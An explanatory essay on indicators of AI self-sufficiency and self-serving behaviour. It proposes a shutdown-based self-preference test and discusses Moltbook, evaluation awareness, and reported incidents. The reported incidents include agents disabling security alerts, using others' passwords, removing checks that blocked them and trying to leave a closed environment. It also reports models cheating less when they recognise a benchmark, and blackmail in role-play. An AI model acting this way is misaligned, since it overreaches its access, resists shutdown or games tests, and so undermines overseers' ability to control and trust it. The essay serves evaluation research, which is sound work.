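Cotra wants somebody to map everything that goes into producing AI, from power plants to chip factories, and record which steps people do and which machines do. In her conversation with Lee, she asks, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She would track that number over time. Nobody has made the map, and her figure for how many people the AIs need, tens of millions, is a guess.

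To take the measurement, a researcher would list the jobs at each site and supplier, then estimate, for each job, how long AI systems could run if nobody did it. Which workers are essential depends on the period, so a published figure needs a time limit. Over a month, the essential workers would include grid operators and some technicians. Over ten years, they would also include most of the people who make chips and mine the raw materials.

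Dividing the number of people who sustain computing by the amount of computing makes different years comparable, but the ratio can mislead. Suppose that 20 million people sustain 50 gigawatts of computing, or 400 people per megawatt. If computing doubles and the workforce stays the same, the ratio falls to 200, even though the machines would stop just as soon if everyone left. The total therefore matters too. The International Energy Agency estimates how much electricity data centres use, which gives a rough denominator, but nobody publishes the number of people.

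A head count can also exaggerate dependence, because companies keep some staff for legal reasons or out of caution. A drill would give better evidence. Staff would leave a site for a fixed period, ready to return, and the operator would record what failed.

### Running and repairing without people

Microsoft carried out something like this drill in 2018, when it sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland and left it on the seabed for two years. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft thought this was partly because nobody was there to bump into them. But people on shore supplied the electricity, and nothing in the container could replace a failed server.

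How long a system runs unattended measures its durability, unless the run outlasts its essential parts. If a building's cooling pumps last ten years, a two-year run is little evidence that the building can maintain itself. The same problem applies to factories. The Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly let robots build other robots for up to 30 days without staff, but people made the parts and dealt with the breakdowns. Companies choose whether to announce such runs, and no public register collects them.

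The share of repairs that machines make would show more about self-sufficiency if it counted only physical repairs and weighted each one by the output that would be lost without it. Restarting an interrupted job, as Meta's software did while training Llama 3, would not count. Suppose that in one month robots replace 95 failed disks and people fix five cooling faults. If each disk left unreplaced would have meant one server-day of lost output, and each cooling fault left unfixed 1,000, the robots made 95% of the repairs but prevented only about 2% of the loss. Operators keep the maintenance records needed for this calculation, but they do not publish the result.

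Robots are easier to track from outside. Cotra would like to see graphs of how robotic hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers make. Lee would watch the same things, and especially cost and ease of repair. He calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because, if only specialised robots were improving fast, he would take that as a sign that people were still doing the last 1% of most jobs. Cotra would look for automation anywhere in the production of AI, whatever the robots' shape. Analysts already estimate how many humanoids are made, but little public data exists on how long they last.

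### Income without a sponsor

An agent's bank balance can grow while other people are paying for it. A stricter measure is

net income = sales − running costs − market value of free help,

where "sales" excludes allowances, gifts and purchases by the agent's developers. Suppose that an agent sells $1,000 of work a month to strangers, receives $300 from its developer and spends $900 on computing. Its balance grows by $400. But if somebody also spends ten hours a month opening accounts and fixing faults, and that work is worth $25 an hour, the agent's net income is −$150.

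A year of positive net income would show that an agent could operate without a sponsor, but not that it could operate without people. Andon Labs publishes financial accounts for simulated businesses, and journalists have reported some figures for its real ones, but nobody audits self-supporting agents more generally.

### Combining measures into one score

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes combining ten measures into one index. The autonomy measure divides the number of actions a system takes without interruption in each task by a cap *H*, limits each result to 1, and averages the results. With a cap of 100, runs of 50, 100 and 400 actions score 0.5, 1 and 1, an average of 0.83.

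This measures only operational autonomy. Chojecki adds "closure" tests of whether a system can maintain and expand itself, which come closer to measuring self-sufficiency. But the proposal's experiments use synthetic data, and a system can score well on a combined index, as on "levels of autonomy", while lacking one ability it needs to keep running.

The proposed measure of self-improvement is more useful. It compares a system that revises itself with a frozen copy:

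improvement = (revised system's later score − earlier score) − (frozen copy's later score − earlier score).

If the revised system's score rises from 60 to 75 while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 65, perhaps because its tools have improved, the revision accounts for 10 of the 15 points gained. The proposal also calls for recording how much of the work of proposing, carrying out and checking each change was done without people. Anthropic's index of research automation describes who does the work, but a comparison with a frozen copy would also show whether the work achieved anything.

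### A test for self-serving behaviour

None of these measures shows whether a system would give up its assigned purpose to keep running or gain resources. A test for that has to give the system a purpose and a chance to benefit by sacrificing that purpose, then check whether the benefit caused the system's choice.

Suppose that an agent has to cut a company's computing bill by switching off every program on a list. In half of the trials, the last program on the list is the agent itself. In the other half, it is a similar program that belongs to another team. The researcher records how often the agent leaves the last program running and calculates

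self-preference = share of trials in which it spares itself − share in which it spares the other program.

An agent that spares itself in 12% of trials and the other program in 11% is careless but shows little sign of favouring itself. If it spares itself in 40% and the other program in 11%, the 29-percentage-point difference needs an explanation. A second test could require the agent to return its unspent budget, but leave it able to move the money to an account that pays for its own computing or, in the comparison, for another team's.

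The instructions should say plainly that the agent must switch itself off and that this takes priority over any other work. Otherwise, an agent that keeps running may only be choosing between conflicting orders, as many of the models in Palisade's first shutdown tests seem to have been.

The test should also avoid drama, with no rival, no secret to exploit and no talk of death. If it resembles a familiar story, a model may just continue the story, as GPT-4o may have done in the simulated fight for energy.

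Evidence of a move towards independence should come from agents that nobody encouraged to persist. OpenLife encouraged its agents to persist, so their efforts to keep going are weak evidence of what the models would have done without encouragement.

Testers should vary the wording and the job, and use the same set of wordings for both versions of the last program. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment that shows why. Researchers in India gave ten language models rules that required them to set aside one of 32 values, such as sympathy. The models followed the rules more often when told that somebody might be monitoring them, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. But the researchers had phrased the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effects of the value and the phrasing.

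The agent also has to understand that the last program on the list is itself. Otherwise, switching that program off shows only that the agent failed to recognise its own name. The researcher can check this by asking other copies of the agent to identify each program.

In the basic test, switching off the last program completes the job, so the agent can't help the job by staying on. In another version, the agent has more work to do the next day. An agent that spares itself only in that version is probably protecting its task, while one that spares itself in both has a more general tendency to keep itself running.

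Finally, a test needs enough trials. If an agent never spares itself in six trials, the true rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a case, the upper limit is about 1%.

### How much a result should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way of weighing such results. Let *L* be how many times more likely the evidence is if a system has a lasting self-serving goal than if it does not. Somebody who begins with an estimate of 5% should move to

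0.05*L* / (0.05*L* + 0.95).

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common such goals are.

Suppose a model blackmails somebody in a story about a threatened machine. A model with a self-serving goal might do this, but so might one playing a part. If having the goal makes blackmail twice as likely, the blackmail raises a 5% estimate that the model has the goal to about 10%.

The controlled test rules out more alternative explanations. If 60% of systems with a lasting self-serving goal would show a clear self-preference in the test, compared with 3% of other systems, that result is 20 times as likely from a system with such a goal. It would raise the estimated probability that the system has one to about 51%. A second result of the same strength from an independent test would raise it to about 95%. Ten variations on one blackmail story would not count as ten independent results,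 because role-play could explain all of them.

Passing the test is also evidence. In this example, 40% of systems with the goal and 97% of those without it would pass, so a pass lowers the estimated probability that a system has the goal from 5% to about 2%.

### Hidden human help on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and quickly became famous. Agents there appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and call for the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

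The security company Wiz then found that anybody could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system, and people could post as agents by sending a simple command.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A value below 0.5 meant regular posting, which suggested that the agent was acting on its timer, while a value above 1 suggested human involvement.

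Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. Li examined six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the hostile manifestos, and traced none of them to a clearly regular account. For two of the six, however, Li could not classify the first account to post from its timing.

The method is suggestive rather than conclusive, because an agent that reacts to events may post irregularly without help, and a person can write a post and schedule it. Li's check on the method, which uses a period of about 44 hours when the site was offline, is also unclear. Li argues in one passage that accounts run by people returned first because somebody had to log each agent in again, and in another that agents on timers returned first because they needed no such help.

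Other estimates differ. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that only 15 to 20% of active posters had some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that its 61 days of data cannot be used to distinguish autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate.

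Even an agent that posted on its own timer would usually be following a person's plan. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set out each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A manifesto, whoever wrote it, does not keep an agent running or bring it any resources. Moltbook would have provided evidence of self-serving behaviour only if agents had neglected their assigned work to obtain something that kept them running.

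### Acts with another explanation

Real incidents can mislead in a similar way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover the alerts as well, but switching them off looks like an attempt to escape oversight.

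In automated audits, OpenAI also found models using other people's passwords or keys to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to leave a closed environment to recover lost data. Developers have good reason to worry about all of these behaviours, but the models seem to have been trying to finish their work. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored.

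An investigator can check an agent's records for signs that it is serving itself rather than its task. An agent that takes a password to finish a job should stop using it once the job is done. If it keeps the password and later uses it to buy more computing power that no task requires, the case for self-serving behaviour is much stronger.

### Models that recognise a test

A controlled test can fail in the other direction if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June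 2026) reported that, within months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models.

How often models recognise a test depends heavily on how realistic the test is. Digital Today reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 before and after the company introduced Deployment Simulation, a method that imitates real use. Infobae gives figures from a November 2026 OpenAI study of how often six models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested.

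| Models and test | Took a test for a test | Took real use for a test |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, usual tests | 99.72% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2, Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Six OpenAI models, test of respecting warnings | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

The November study found that recognising a test did not make the models behave better. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many had misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test only approximately matched the real cases, so some of the gap between the test and real use may have other causes.

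The results for Anthropic's models are different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single situation.

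Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity for signs that they regard an audit as a test and that this affects a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

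*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. This need not contradict the result for Fable 5.2, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently. The paper also notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

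A system's ability to recognise tests matters most when a test finds nothing. In the worked example, a pass lowered the estimate from 5% to 2%. If systems with a self-serving goal recognised 80% of tests and always behaved well in those tests, they would pass 88% of the time, compared with 97% for other systems. A pass would then lower the estimate only to about 4.6%.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using real tasks and tools, since models notice inconsistencies in simulated ones. They can also run the same situation with and without a statement that it is a test, to see how much believing this changes what the model does. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can adjust it directly. The same paper on disposition drift describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved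 in a test as it did with real users. Tests that copy ordinary use will seldom give an agent the chance to copy itself or divert money, because ordinary users seldom do.

### Indicators to watch

The first five indicators in the table concern whether AI systems could manage without people, and the last three concern whether a system acts for itself.

| Indicator | What it measures | What would count | What would count against | Who could check it |
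|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed, in total and per megawatt | Dependence on human labour | The total falls while computing grows | Only the ratio falls | Researchers with access to operators and suppliers |
| Longest unattended run | Ability to keep going without staff | A site outlasts its essential parts by replacing them | The site runs down, or people help remotely | Independent observers at the site |
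| Machines' share of physical repairs, weighted by lost output | Ability to maintain equipment | The share approaches 100%, including repairs to the robots | People still make the repairs that keep a site open | Auditors with maintenance records |
| Humanoid robots' numbers, cost and working life | Supply of general-purpose machine labour | Cheap robots work for years at varied jobs | Sales grow, but the robots need frequent repair or do little useful work | Industry analysts and buyers |
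| Net income after subsidies | Ability to do without a sponsor | A positive figure for a year, from unconnected customers | Gifts, allowances or free labour cover a loss | Accountants who can see the books and staff hours |
| Self-preference in a controlled test | Willingness to give up a task to continue or gain resources | A clear difference in every wording, even once the task is over | No difference, or one that clearer instructions remove | Outside evaluators with access to the model |
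| Change in self-preference when a model believes it is in a test | Whether good test results can be trusted | Self-preference appears only when the model thinks the situation is real | The same low rate whatever the model believes | Developers, and evaluators with access to internal activity |
| Incidents in real use | Self-serving behaviour outside tests | An agent diverts resources to itself when no instruction or task calls for it | Records show a human order, a misunderstanding or an attempt to finish the task | Investigators with complete records |
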